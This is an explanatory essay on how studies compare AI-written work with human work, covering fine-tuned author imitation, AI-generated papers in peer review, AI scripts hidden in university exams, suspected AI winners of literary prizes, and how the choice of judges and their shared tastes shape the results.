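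Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language that experts had used to tell AI prose from human prose. Consistent with this, a commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts also chose prompted excerpts less often when the detector scored them as more AI-like. But the density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of that link, leaving most of it unexplained. Experts may have disliked the prose itself, or recognized it as AI-written and marked it down for that reason.

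The fine-tuned models had an advantage over the writers because they trained on the author's complete works, while the writers received twenty passages. The researchers also supplied the content, and a 450-word excerpt doesn't test plot. The result supports a claim about how well a model specially trained for an author can imitate that author's prose over a page or so. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of only $81 per author.

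GPT-4o was among the models that lost in the first condition, where trained readers preferred human literary prose by almost five to one, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o won. If the researchers had tested only the first condition, many people would have wrongly concluded that AI of that generation couldn't write at this level. The prompt in that condition included twenty samples and an expert description of the style. A negative result from a one-line prompt is even weaker evidence of what a model can't do.

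A plain prompt shows what most people who want a story from a chatbot will get, because they type a request and don't train a model on someone's collected works. To support a claim that the AI lacks the ability, researchers need to have tried hard to bring it out, with several prompts, more than one model and, where possible, fine-tuning.

### AI-written papers in a workshop's peer review

The best-known case of heavy selection comes from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company. In 2025 its researchers and their academic partners submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The conference leadership, the workshop's organizers and a university ethics board agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out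 of reviewing such papers. The team had arranged in advance to withdraw any AI paper that did well.

The system came up with the ideas, wrote and ran the code, and wrote the papers. People gave it the workshop's theme and, as Lu and colleagues report, filtered the most promising outputs at each stage. The full count shows how much filtering there was:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas generated | 161 |
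| Ideas chosen | 3 |
| Attempts at the experiments | 30 |
| Papers written | 37 |
| Papers submitted | 3 |
| Papers scoring above the acceptance threshold | 1 |

The successful paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. It reported that a proposed training method did not help, which suited a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The other two papers did not qualify for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

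The title of Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) slightly overstates the result, because the paper was withdrawn and never published. In the text, Sakana AI acknowledges that the organizers skipped their final review of the withdrawn paper and could in theory have rejected it. Lu and colleagues later added that the organizers thought acceptance very likely.

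During the AI Scientist's experiments, an AI judge compares versions of the code and carries the best one forward, so the system deserves the credit for the resulting improvement. People then chose among the finished papers for coherence and scientific quality, which Yamada and colleagues compare to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor's judgment is part of the reason a lab's papers get accepted.

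Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have written the same three papers without any filtering, only at a greater total cost. This is true, and it is enough to support the claim that the system can produce a paper that passes review at such a workshop, but it doesn't show how often the system does so. If reviewers had seen all 37 papers and rejected the other 34, the acceptance rate would have been under 3%. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to see whether at least one paper could pass review, and they left the rate for future work.

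Even for selected papers, three submissions are too few to estimate an acceptance rate precisely. One acceptance in three is compatible with a 20% chance for each paper, and also with a 70% chance, like that of the workshop's average submission. At 20%, at least one of the three would be accepted about half the time, and at 70%, no more than one would be accepted about a fifth of the time.

Picking the best paper also helps only with faults that the picker notices. The team examined the code behind the paper that had passed both selection and peer review, and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the paper's results unreliable.

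### Later systems and stricter tests

Other systems reached conference reviewers with more human help. Carl, a competitor of The AI Scientist, had papers accepted in 2025 to an ICLR track with deliberately lower requirements. Sakana AI notes that people wrote the related-work sections and polished the language, and that the reviewers on average recommended rejection. Intology's Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. The acceptance is impressive, but it was the joint work of people and an AI system.

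The Agents4Science conference in October 2025 required an AI to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete and that three AI reviewers scored each of these. A human expert then assessed the top 79. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of the accepted papers, counts 48 acceptances, only five of them entirely AI-generated. No purely human papers competed, so the results can't show how AI papers compare with them.

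By 2026, AI systems could produce many more papers, and developers often used AI reviewers to judge them. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 research problems from recent papers at top conferences. It beat the best published human result on 86 of them, and two AI reviewers gave its papers higher average ratings than they gave papers those conferences had accepted. Nam and colleagues report the total number of problems, so readers can also see the 21 failures. The technical gains are strong evidence of ability because anyone can rerun the code. The ratings are weaker evidence, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one of the two AI reviewers can't be trusted on its own.

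Letting the system choose its own question makes the task harder. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI agent chose the question for each of five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favorable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty.

AI-written papers failed stricter tests in 2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original scientists had proposed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that an AI judge passed 21 of 135 submissions from nine agents for research integrity, and none on all three of its standards, which also covered completeness and scientific quality. A paper failed a standard if it failed any one criterion, so a paper with a single serious fault counted the same as a hopeless one. Giving the agents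 more time did not reliably improve the results.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. The papers' human authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Elicitation may also have limited the agent's performance, since it stopped with more than half of its budget unspent even though the researchers had encouraged it to use the rest.

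To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the software its developer had built for it. Nearly all the same failures appeared, including persisting with approaches that weren't working. This makes the negative result more reliable than one from a single setup, at least for models of mid-2026. The researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

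## Hidden AI entries in live exams and prizes

Judges who assess an AI entry hidden in a real exam or competition are doing their ordinary job. They have a full load of entries to get through, a student's degree or a writer's prize money depends on their decisions, and nobody has told them to expect work by an AI. This makes the test realistic, but the judges haven't agreed to take part, the other entrants may lose out, and the researchers have little control over the judging.

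### Consent, fairness and control

Asking markers for consent in advance would tell them what to look for, so researchers have used partial substitutes. They can get approval from the institution, ask markers for permission after the marking ends, or warn judges that some entries are AI-written without saying which, as in the workshop test of The AI Scientist. Markers who are asked afterward can keep their grades out of the study, but they have already spent their time on the marking. Asking afterward can also bias the result if the markers who refuse are those who gave the AI high grades and feel embarrassed.

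Hidden AI entries can harm other entrants when the number of top grades or prizes is limited. If every exam script over 70 earns a first, an extra script doesn't affect anyone else's grade. But if a course gives firsts only to its top ten scripts, five AI scripts among those ten would deprive five students of a first, unless the researchers remove them before the department settles the grades. In a writing competition, a hidden AI story can take another entrant's place on the shortlist, even if the organizers withdraw it before the final.

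At least one competition has deliberately included a hidden AI entry. In 2023 a science writers' association in Jiangsu, China, invited a professor to enter its science-fiction contest with an AI-generated story. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such cases, that the organizer kept the experiment from the judges and that the story, which took 66 rounds of prompting, shared second prize with 17 others. About 90 of the roughly 200 entries won something, so an average story had nearly an even chance of an award.

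Researchers also have no control over how the entries are judged. In an ordinary exam, one person usually marks each script, so a single harsh marker can pull down the AI's average, and the marker's comments may be brief. A study with recruited judges could have three people grade every script and explain their grades.

### The University of Reading exams

Scarfe and colleagues ran their exam study in the summer of 2023. The university's ethics lead classed it as quality assurance, which needed no research ethics submission, and senior staff approved it unanimously. The markers did not know about the study and had not consented to it. The university paid for the extra marking of the added scripts. After the analysis, the researchers invited all the markers to two sessions about the study, and they describe the markers as very supportive.

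The university's technology staff created accounts for 33 invented students, and these accounts were used to submit 63 scripts across five psychology modules. These made up about 5% of the scripts in most modules, which kept the extra marking manageable and limited the number of similar answers.

| Module | Exam type | Student scripts | AI scripts | AI scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
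| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Students took the exams at home with access to books and the internet. In the short-answer exams, they had two and a half hours to answer four of six questions in up to 200 words each. In the essay exams, they had eight hours to write one 1,500-word essay.

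The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-sentence prompt that asked for references to the literature and set a length. They requested 160 words for short answers, because GPT-4 tended to overrun, and 2,000 for essays, because it tended to stop early. If an essay was still too short, they asked GPT-4 to continue and joined the pieces without smoothing the transitions. They deleted any reference lists, which the exams did not require, and formatted the essays' headings, but changed nothing else. When several invented students answered the same question, the researchers generated a new answer for each and discarded none. The scripts are therefore what a student would have got by pasting in the question and using whatever came back. One final-year question was a small exception, because it asked students to choose a well-designed object and the researchers chose the object for GPT-4.

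In four of the five modules, the median AI grade was higher than the median student grade. British universities divide degrees into classes, most of them ten percentage points wide. The AI's lead averaged just over half a class and approached a full class in one first-year module. These comparisons exclude the four scripts that markers had flagged for possible misconduct.

Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts would outperform the same number of random student scripts. For a module with 16 AI scripts, they drew 16 student scripts at random, checked whether the median AI grade was higher than the median student grade, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI median was higher in nearly every draw in four modules, but in only 19% of draws in the final-year module. A plain average of the five modules gives about the published figure, but it counts three final-year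 scripts as heavily as 16 first-year ones. Weighting each module by its number of AI scripts would give about 96%.

The 83.4% figure comes from comparing groups of scripts, so it is not the chance that one AI script beats one student script. Suppose that a single AI script beats a single student script 70% of the time, and that both sets of grades follow bell curves with the same spread. The AI median would then beat the median of 16 random student scripts about 99% of the time, because random variation largely cancels out within a group. An easier figure to interpret is the 16% of student scripts that got a higher grade than the median AI script in the same module.

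In the final-year module, the AI essays were graded toward the lower end of the students' range. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but are wary of reading much into three essays. If the AI essays had been exactly as good as the students', three of them would still have done this badly about one time in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than final-year students, but better evidence that its lead in the other modules did not extend to this one, since essays with that lead would rarely have ranked so low.

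Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some students used AI, which the university banned in these exams but couldn't stop them from using at home. Pasting in GPT-4's answers would have raised the students' grades, so the AI's lead over unaided students would be larger than the study found. But some students may have edited AI answers and made them worse, which would have the opposite effect.

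### What "undetected" meant

Scarfe and colleagues counted an AI script as detected if the marker flagged it for any poor academic practice or misconduct, even without mentioning AI. Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI, and if only those count as detections, 97% went undetected.

The markers had standard guidance to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course and references that didn't fit the claims. ChatGPT was in the news daily, and some markers had put exam questions into it to compare its answers with scripts they suspected, or had run suspicious answers through online AI detectors. But the university's submission and grading software had no built-in AI detector, and nobody asked the markers to judge whether each script was written by AI.

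A marker may suspect AI and still not report it. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that ChatGPT wrote a script. In a study that asks for a guess, she would answer "AI". In a live exam she might say nothing, because a report could start a misconduct case against a student who has a 30% chance of being innocent. The 94% figure therefore measures how often the exam system failed to act on AI scripts, which is what a university worried about cheating needs to know, but not how well lecturers can recognize AI writing.

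The published detection rates cover only the AI scripts, so they don't show how often markers flagged students' work. If markers had also flagged 6% of the students' scripts, a flag would have been no evidence that a script was AI-written.

Scarfe and colleagues argue that their 6% detection rate probably overstates how often the university would catch real cheats, because real cheats could edit the text or refine their prompts. Literary judges often don't look for AI. The novelist 里見 (Satomi, 2025), who judged a Japanese prize for young writers, wrote in his published comments, *小説部門：講評*, that judges can't spot every kind of cheating and that he reads entries assuming good faith.

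### Later exams, and students who use AI

*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) repeated the covert design on harder material at ETH Zurich. The researchers entered answers by two OpenAI models in two take-home exams for a third-year algorithms course. Each exam had four exercises in which students had to design algorithms and prove that they worked. The 134 students in the first exam and 122 in the second had two weeks and could use all their course materials. The graders, doctoral students and top students from earlier years, were told about the experiment only after they had finished grading. The researchers then asked for permission to use the results, and all the graders agreed.

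GPT-4o failed. o1-preview, which OpenAI released four months later, passed and beat the median student on some exercises, although both models made unjustified claims and misleading arguments. The results come from very few scripts, since each model submitted one set of answers per exam, and the course tended to attract students who specialized in theory.

Ding and colleagues describe their results as a realistic lower bound on what the models could do, because they used plain prompts and mostly withheld the lecture notes. But a member of the teaching team generated three answers to each exercise and picked the best, which a student who didn't understand the material could not have done as well. The team also removed headings, bullet points, repeated questions and visible thinking from the answers. This made the blinding more secure than at Reading, but it also made the entries less like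 what a student would get by copying a model's reply.

The ETH paper also cites a 2024 test by Richards and colleagues, in which markers blindly graded 90 computer science scripts by students and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's undergraduate scripts all passed, but its postgraduate scripts all failed. Together with the results from Reading's final-year module, this suggests that the models of 2023 and 2024 did worse on more advanced work. None of these studies shows how current models would do, and o1-preview's pass suggests that a failing result can quickly become outdated.

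It would now be hard to repeat the Reading study with a comparison group of students who had not used AI. *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites surveys in which 88% of British undergraduates in 2025, and 94% in 2026, said they used AI to help with assessments. That help could range from checking an explanation to writing the whole essay. Unless the exam was supervised, most of the student scripts would therefore involve some AI help. In an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, students may write code with AI and are then examined on it.

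### The 2026 literary prizes

Anyone can enter an AI-written story in a competition without telling the organizers, and the judges then treat it like every other story. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize is the best-known suspected case. According to The Free Press (2026), the prize's readers and then a panel of five judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25 and finally to five regional winners. The judging was anonymous. In May, soon after the announcement, readers alleged that one of the winning stories was AI-written.

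Pangram, a company that makes an AI detector, then tested every regional winner in the prize's archive, back to 2012. It reported strong signs of AI use in three of the five winners from 2026 and one of the five from 2025. According to Scroll.in, a researcher at the company said that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, disagreed. In May its director-general, Farook (2026), said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that all the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI. The Foundation would not run unpublished stories through AI checkers, which it considered fallible, because of concerns about consent and ownership. It then interviewed the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. In June, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize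 Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". It kept all five winners, and one of the accused stories later won the overall prize. Dancey-Downs reports in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the magazine Granta, which had published the winners, decided to stop entering partnerships over which it has no editorial control.

Drafts and file histories can show that someone worked on a story over weeks, but they are weaker evidence of where the sentences came from, since a writer could type in a chatbot's text a little at a time. A detector measures how closely a text resembles AI writing, which doesn't establish how the text was written. The detector flagged none of the older winners, which is evidence that it doesn't simply mistake this kind of fiction for AI writing. However, most of those stories predate modern chatbots, and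 a person who reads a lot of AI prose may begin to write like it. Each organization also has an interest in its conclusion, since the Foundation depends on trust in its prize and Pangram on trust in its detector.

The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute in October. The Atlantic defended its report on the flagged winner by noting that the same detector had rated the 25 previous winning stories as entirely human. The prize's investigators examined drafts and timestamps for a month and found that the writer had spent 27 hours on the story. NPR also reports that a 2023 study found many detectors misclassified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, but that the study predates Pangram and most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, warns against accusing a writer based on a detector alone.

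The Prix Goncourt, the leading French literary award, reached the opposite conclusion about one of its entries. It dropped the novel from its longlist after an investigation, although the author denied using AI. Dancey-Downs notes that even writers who never used AI will find such suspicion hard to shake off.

### The denominator problem

Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* describes a web novel, known to be largely AI-generated, that won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. AlphaPolis then changed its rules and cancelled the book edition. The awards are good evidence that such a novel could win over those judges and readers. They don't show how good AI stories usually are, because many other AI novels may have entered and lost.

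The missing number is the denominator, the total from which the AI winners came. Consider a contest with five winners, like the Commonwealth prize, and suppose that AI stories make up a share *s* of the entries. If they are exactly as good and as varied as the others, each winner has a chance *s* of being AI-written. The chance of three or more AI winners is then:

10*s*³(1 − *s*)² + 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵

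If AI and human stories were equally likely to win, the chance of at least three AI winners out of five would be about 6% if 20% of the entries were AI stories, and 50% if half were. The table also estimates, from three AI winners out of five, how likely an AI story was to win compared with a human one. If 20% of the entries were AI stories, for example, there would be four human entries for each AI entry but 1.5 AI winners for each human winner, so an AI story would have been 4 × 1.5 = 6 times as likely to win.

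| AI share of entries | Chance of three or more AI winners if AI stories are no better | Success rate of AI stories relative to human ones if three of five winners are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 28.5 times |
| 20% | 6% | 6 times |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 94% | 0.4 times |

The same three wins would therefore be a remarkable success for AI in the table's top row but a poor result in the bottom row. The ratios in the last column are also very uncertain because there were only five winners.

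Organizers rarely know what share of entries used AI, and their guesses leave a wide range. 김 (Kim, 2026) reports in *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*, a Korean article on Japanese prizes, that entries to the Hayakawa SF Contest rose from about 400 in a normal year to 1,012. A source at the publisher guessed that at least two or three in ten used generative AI. If every entry above the usual 400 used AI, the share would be about 60%. If five winners were chosen at random, the chance that three or more had used AI would be 6% at a share of 20% and 68% at a share of 60%.

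Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, for fiction built on scientific ideas, is unusual in publishing how many of its entries used AI. According to Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs the award, the rules admit work by AI, and the organizers don't give the judges any personal information about entrants. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏 ジュニア部門は 飯島敬大氏* (2026) reports that in the round decided in February 2026, the organizers classed 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-made, up from 93 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If 23% of the entries in that division used AI and these were no better than the rest, the chance of three or more of the four winners having used AI would be only about 4%.

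This evidence for AI has two weaknesses. The count combines the general division with one for children, and if AI entries made up 40% of the general division, the chance would rise to 18%. The organizers also counted very slight uses of AI. According to Yu, the grand prize winner apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease, while another winner extensively rewrote material produced by ChatGPT. The result may show only that skilled writers had begun to use AI for small jobs. The count will soon stop, because Nikkei announced in November that the award would end after its current round (*第14回 日経「星新一賞」公式ウェブサイト*, 2026).

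Even if we knew what share of entries AI wrote, the results would be better evidence about the best AI stories than about the average one. The Commonwealth prize chose about one story in 1,560. Suppose that judges score human stories at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and AI stories at 45, with a standard deviation of 12. If a story needs 82 to win, about one human story in 1,500 and one AI story in 1,000 will win. The AI stories win more often despite their lower average because their scores vary more. If AI stories had a higher average but varied little, they might almost never win.

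### Contests where writers declare AI use

A contest can find out its share of AI entries by asking entrants whether they used AI, and they have less reason to lie if the rules allow it. The University of California, Santa Barbara did this in a 2024 student competition, which Park (2026), the head judge for short stories, describes in *Creative Writing and AI*. Each entrant documented in a separate file how they had made their story. The three judges read the stories without these files, took notes independently and combined their scores before finding out who had used AI.

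Humans alone wrote 16 of the 41 stories, AI alone wrote four, and humans and AI together wrote 21. The winner was a collaboration. Its author wrote a draft in a mixture of Chinese and English, used the AI model Claude 3 Sonnet to translate it and expand the descriptions, then revised the result. Since collaborations made up just over half the entries, there was about a 50% chance that one would win even if AI made no difference to quality.

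The four AI-only stories all scored in the middle of the ranking. If that means the middle half, four randomly chosen stories would all land there only about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the AI's stories varied less than the others, much as GPT-4's scripts at Reading clustered together, but four stories are too few to establish it. The result of a prize for the best story would not have shown this pattern, because none of the four came close to winning.

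The human comparison group was weak, since most entrants had less than a year of practice in creative writing. Writing times varied widely. One human-only story took 15 to 30 hours, and all three judges were sure it had involved a lot of AI. One of the AI-only stories took less than an hour, but many of the collaborations took longer than the judges had expected. Park's results fit the modest claim that students using an early-2024 AI could quickly produce a story of middling quality for a student contest.

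Other contests accept only work made with AI. Dancey-Downs describes the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French prize for fiction written by a language model. It opened in October 2026, and entrants must submit their prompts. Gwern's *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* archives the finalists of another 2026 contest. Such contests can show which ways of using AI produce the stories that judges like best, but, as at the Agents4Science conference, no purely human work competes.

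The Jiangsu association now also judges AI-assisted work separately, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *五十多篇AI辅助创作的科幻小说获奖了，它们是这样被评选出来的* (2026). Its 2026 contest had a track for AI-assisted science fiction, in which writers had to explain how they used AI. This track gave awards to 53 of more than 100 valid entries, while the contest as a whole gave awards to 667 of 1,451. The award rates were fairly similar, at up to about half in the AI track and 46% overall. But they can't show whether the AI-assisted stories were as good as the rest, because those stories competed only with one another and the judges rejected any that seemed wholly AI-generated and were also hollow or formulaic.

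## Choosing the judges and allowing for their agreement

Researchers who build their own comparison have to recruit judges, whereas an exam or a literary prize already has them. People with different training can reach opposite verdicts on the same work, so a result holds only for the kind of judge recruited. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than one might expect, because people who share a taste tend to make the same mistakes.

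### Who should judge for which claim

Suppose a hospital has an AI system write letters that explain biopsy results to patients, and wants to compare them with letters written by doctors. At least four groups could judge the letters.

| Judges | What they can assess | Claim they can support |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists: pathologists who study this type of tumour | Whether the letter describes the tumour correctly | The letters are accurate |
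| General experts: family doctors | Whether the letter contains what the next doctor needs | The letters meet ordinary professional standards |
| The people the work is for: patients with such results | Whether they understand the letter and know what to do next | The letters serve patients |
| Lay readers: members of the public | Whether the letter seems clear and kind | People in general like the letters |

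The hospital needs at least patients and pathologists as judges, because a patient may prefer a letter that names the wrong tumour and a pathologist may approve one that no patient can follow. Lay readers are the easiest to recruit and often stand in for patients, but someone who isn't worried about cancer may read the letter differently.

General experts can miss mistakes that a specialist would catch. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in their own subfields. The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. They also found that AI reviewers often made mistakes because they lacked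 knowledge of a subfield's conventions about methods. A scientist from a neighbouring field might have accepted some of these mistaken criticisms.

Studies use the word "expert" loosely. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) used two expert judges, both graduate psychology students with creative writing experience. They may be good readers, but their judgments don't show what a fiction editor would think of the stories.

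### Poems judged by people who rarely read poetry

In the best-known poetry study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) used poems by ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they chose five fairly short and not very famous poems by each poet, then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each, whatever their quality.

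Smithsonian Magazine reports that in the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitations. They guessed the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they were assigned.

In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. The researchers told some of them that a human had written the poems and others that an AI had, and told 230 nothing about who wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human* and report that these 230 people gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for how good they were, and the human poems 4.18.

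Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained more often that human poems didn't "make sense" than that AI poems didn't. A difficult poem may reward study, but a casual reader with ten poems to read has little reason to study it. Porter and Machery also suggest that readers took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author. Readers who liked the AI poems more would then credit them to people, which would explain how accuracy could fall below chance.

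The ten poems in the second experiment were also poorly matched. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the AI poems imitated the other five poets. Readers who find Chaucer and Eliot difficult might also have preferred real poems by Byron and Whitman to theirs.

### Whether trained readers share the preference

Davis, a computer scientist, read all the poems and called ChatGPT's banal, with hardly an original thought or phrase. One was mostly a quotation from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another took its first stanza from Dickinson. But Davis thinks it may be perfectly reasonable for readers to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. Davis knew which poems were ChatGPT's, so the judgment was not blind.

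Davis also showed that the poems were easy to tell apart. Nearly all of ChatGPT's had simple rhymes in a regular pattern, and a rule based only on rhyme and stanza form identified the source of about 88% of the poems. Davis devised the rule after seeing the answers, so that figure overstates its accuracy, but the rule also correctly classed 85% of the 702 poems in a separate anthology as human. The readers therefore guessed poorly because they didn't know what ChatGPT's poems were like, not because the two sets were alike.

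According to a critique in Literary Hub, the experiment measured how people like to be communicated with more than it measured poetry, and rhyme may have favoured ChatGPT. A Czech study fits this suggestion. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the beginnings of 16 Czech poems and had it write the next stanza of each. It often added rhyme to modern poems whose poets had used almost none. The 126 readers, mostly lay people, gave the AI stanzas an average liking score of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.4 for the originals, and guessed the source correctly 45.8% of the time. Readers with more background in poetry guessed no better, but only eight were professionals.

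Readers with more training have also struggled to identify AI poems. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged 54% of established poets' work to be human, and 52% of the AI's. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people with some knowledge of English poetry correctly identified about 45% of the AI poems and 43% of the human ones. That paper concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, but 320 guesses are far too little evidence for that claim. Neither result shows whether the readers thought the AI poems were good.

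In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature majors ranked 40 sets of three unlabelled poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set contained a human poem, one by GPT-5.2, and one by GPT-5.2 with extra guidance. The human poems averaged 48.8 out of a possible 80 points, the guided AI poems 45.0, and the unguided AI poems 26.2. The gap between the human and guided poems could be due to chance. These judges did not favour the AI poems, though they too were ranking how human the poems seemed.

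*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compared earlier studies and found that AI writing tended to win with lay judges and lose with literary experts. For example, experts preferred the Argentine writer Patricio Pron's film synopses to GPT-4's. But the studies with expert judges also compared AI with professional writers, while one of the studies that AI won had lay readers compare it with average writers. The difference in human writers may therefore explain part of the pattern. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this problem by showing experts and lay readers the same pairs of texts, and the two groups still disagreed about quality before the AI was fine-tuned.

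Marco and colleagues also modelled the preferences of 101 readers using measurable features of the texts. One cluster of readers, mostly lay, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly expert, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed. Lay readers and experts had mostly read different collections of texts, which may explain some of this difference. However, *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar split over very short Spanish stories, in which occasional readers cared more about entertainment and ease of reading than about form.

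Mostly lay readers have still preferred AI poems in another language and with a newer model. It is still uncertain whether poets and critics share this preference, because the trained readers in these studies mostly judged whether poems seemed human, and the experts who judged quality mostly read prose. Poets' and critics' judgments could also change with the model, as experts' judgments of fiction did after fine-tuning in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiments.

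Lay readers can disagree with literary opinion even when no AI is involved. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) describes a 2015 study of human poems that measured quality by where the poems were published. Lay judges often rated the "good" poems lowest and the "bad" ones highest. Davis recalls an older experiment, published by the critic I. A. Richards in 1929, in which students commented on thirteen unsigned poems. They were cool toward a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was at its height in 1929, and praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes.

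### When agreement is shared taste

Even if the lay judges in the 2015 study had all agreed with one another, they would still have disagreed with the editors who chose the poems. The editors might agree among themselves because they recognise quality, or because they learned the same preferences from the same teachers. *Judge homogeneity* means that judges share training or taste, so they make the same errors and adding more of them provides little information.

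The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a poem's score depends on its quality, how well it suits a taste that all the judges share, and each judge's quirks. The table shows how much each source contributes to the variation in scores for two imaginary panels of 16 judges.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to quality | 50 | 20 |
| Variance due to shared taste | 0 | 30 |
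| Variance due to individual quirks | 50 | 50 |
| Correlation between two judges' scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between two judges' errors | 0 | 0.375 |
| Effective number of judges | 16 | 2.4 |

Judges agree with one another equally well on both panels, because quality and shared taste together account for half the variance in scores on each panel. But in panel B, most of that agreement comes from shared taste. If error means everything in a score other than quality, 30 of the 80 points of error variance in panel B are common to all the judges, so the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.375.

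The last row comes from a standard formula. If *n* judges have equally large errors and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*, the average of their scores is as precise as the average of this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 16 judges whose errors correlate at 0.3, this gives

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) = 16 / 5.5 ≈ 2.9

so the 16 judges carry the information of about three. Averaging cancels the quirks but leaves the shared error in place. With the same correlation, 100 judges carry the information of 3.3, and no panel can exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3.

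Recruiting different kinds of judges helps more. Suppose eight of the 16 are poets and eight are lay readers, and that errors correlate at 0.3 within each group but not between the groups. The panel then provides as much information as about five independent judges, instead of three. The researchers should still report the two groups separately, because an average across both doesn't describe the taste of either.

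Shared taste biases the comparison most when it favours one source. If all the judges like regular rhyme and nearly all the AI poems have it, the AI poems gain an advantage that adding more poems won't remove. Researchers can test for this by adding a rhymed and an unrhymed version of the same poem to the review pool. If the judges consistently score the rhymed version higher, rhyme may explain part of the AI's lead. Checking outcomes can also help in fields where that is possible.

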